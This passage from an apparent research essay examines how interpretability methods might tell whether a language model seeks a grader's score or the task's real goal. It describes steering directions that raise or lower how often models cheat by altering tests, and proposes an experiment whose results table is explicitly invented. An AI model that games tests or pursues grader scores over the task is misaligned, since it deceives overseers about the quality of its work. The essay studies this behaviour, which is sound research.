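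In Gemma, the researchers could almost completely control which task the model chose. They added the vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they went from pushing strongly against a task to pushing strongly for it, the model's chance of choosing it rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The researchers picked the range of strengths after seeing the results, and pushing only one task had a weaker effect, but these details can't explain such a large difference.

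They also tested whether the vector follows a fixed property, such as harmlessness. Harmless tasks normally score higher on the vector than harmful ones. When they told the model to play an evil character, the harmful tasks scored higher, but the harmless ones still scored higher on the probe that used the other model's summaries. When they told the model that it adored cheese, tasks about cheese scored higher on the vector than before. So the vector seems to represent how favourable a task is to whichever character the model is playing.

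This variable is the agent's own preference, which should control choice in both kinds of agent, so it doesn't support evaluation-seeking even though it looks like a score. Adding the vector to a task is like raising the number that Turner's planner compares. To learn what motivates the model, researchers would have to find out what raises the preference. For example, they could tell the model that a task would please its grader but wouldn't help its user, and see whether the vector's rating of the task goes up. Gilg and colleagues' probe could be useful for such a test, though they weren't studying graders.

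Some models also seem to represent how likely they are to succeed. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would solve a problem, and found that it needed fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer. They call these "value neurons". Setting them to zero in a single layer reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. They compared this with several other ways of choosing the same number of neurons:

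| Neurons set to zero | Average score on the maths problems |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Chosen at random | 74.6% |
| Chosen by a probe that predicts the next word | 76.4% |
| Chosen for their large weights | 71.6% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a standard method for removing unneeded parts | 65.8% |

In a smaller test, the same treatment damaged reasoning much more than the recall of facts. Xu and colleagues still call the causal evidence preliminary. Retraining the probe might select different neurons, and the chosen neurons might simply have unusually large activations, in which case losing them would impair any network.

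The neurons predict whether an answer will be correct, and someone who only wants to solve a problem also needs to judge whether they are making progress. The neurons therefore aren't evidence that the model wants a reward, despite the word "reward" in the paper's title. Setting them to zero shows that the model needs something in them, but it doesn't test motive. One way to test motive would be to raise the model's expectation that a wrong answer will succeed and check whether it then prefers that answer. Even that would show only that the model's choices follow its expectations.

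### Directions that change how often a model cheats

Researchers have also changed how often a model cheats by adding or subtracting directions in its activations, which might seem a more direct way to find evaluation-seeking. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes a direction that represents how badly a task is going. On one impossible task, the unedited model cheated 41% of the time. Adding the direction raised this to 75%, and adding twice as much raised it to 87%. On another task, where the model normally cheated 97% of the time, subtracting the direction reduced the cheating. The edits changed how long the model tried honest fixes before altering the test, but not whether it thought the task was possible.

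The cheating here depends on something other than the target or the score. This shows when the model turns to cheating, but not what the cheating is for. Similarly, a student who copies an answer because an exam is going badly may want the marks, or may just want the exam to be over.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes a direction derived from cheating on programming tasks. Steering against it also reduces cheating in ordinary language tasks, but steering toward it while the model writes short stories makes the characters lie more. The direction may therefore represent something like dishonesty, with no particular connection to graders. A researcher who had studied it only in programming tasks could easily have called it a desire for reward.

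### An experiment that could decide the matter

To find out which account fits a particular model, researchers would have to locate what it expects to happen and what it expects the grader to say, set the two against each other, and watch what it chooses. With a language model that runs the diamond workshop, this might go as follows:

1. **Separate the variables.** Give the model plans in all four combinations of many or no diamonds and a high or low score. Train one probe for the expected diamonds and another for the expected score. If the examples included only plans where the two agree, both probes might find the same thing.
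2. **Check the edits.** Raise the expected score in the model's activations and ask it for forecasts. It should forecast a higher score and the same number of diamonds. Do the same for the diamonds, and make sure that random edits of the same size change neither forecast.
3. **Set them against each other.** Offer the model two plans it likes equally and edit what it expects from one of them. Then see which plan it picks.

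Clear results would look something like this, with invented numbers:

| Edit to one of the plans | A diamond-seeker picks that plan | A score-seeker picks that plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| More diamonds, same score | 90% | 50% |
| Higher score, same diamonds | 50% | 90% |
| Higher score, fewer diamonds | 10% | 90% |

The researchers have to hold the other variable fixed, or a diamond-seeker might take a higher score as a sign of more diamonds.

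A score-seeker would need one more test, because it may want the score only to protect some other aim. The researchers could convince the model that nobody will see the score or use it for anything. If it still picks the plan with the higher score, it probably wants the score for its own sake, or at least has a habit of pursuing it.

In the closest existing experiment, Højmark and colleagues set the grader's preferences against those of users or developers. But training a model on documents can alter more than the intended belief, and they didn't locate the variables that the model's choice depended on. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) offers a start on methods for locating such variables. It uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept to derive separate directions for taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. However, being aware of a grader, expecting a score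 and wanting one are different things.

### What stands in the way

The main obstacle is that networks keep the same information in several places. The 11 cheese channels didn't account for all of the maze agent's cheese-seeking. When Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented their 122 heads from attending to the task, the model still did it almost as well as before. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250. Yet the same 122 heads were enough for the model to work when nearly all the others in the later layers were blocked. So one set of activations can be enough to do a job that other sets also do.

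It is therefore easier to show that the expected score affects a model's choice than to show that it doesn't. If we edit the expected score while holding the expected diamonds fixed, and the choice changes, we have good evidence that the score matters. If the choice stays the same, the score may not affect it, or the model may be using a copy of the score that nobody has found. The conclusion that an agent wants only diamonds depends on finding no change.

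The effect of an edit may also fade. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that a language model recomputes its goal at each word from the instructions and what it has written so far. If so, the researchers would have to repeat the edit at every step. The model would also reread its own earlier text, which might contradict the edit, for example by saying that the tray will be empty.

Researchers also have to decide which variables to look for. A probe for diamonds will respond to clear quartz too unless its training examples include some quartz, so an agent that wants transparent stones could be mistaken for one that wants diamonds. This is Shah's worry again, and looking inside the network helps with it only if someone thinks to include quartz in the examples.

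Finally, the answer may depend on the situation. The maze agent's interest in cheese varied with how close the cheese looked, and the preferences that Gilg and colleagues measured changed with the character the model was playing. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given range of situations. They suggest that in ordinary conversation a model might rely on what usually satisfies users, but think about graders when a task resembles its training. The same model could then base its choices on the diamonds in the workshop and on the checker's score in a programming test, and the experiment's result would be correct in both cases.
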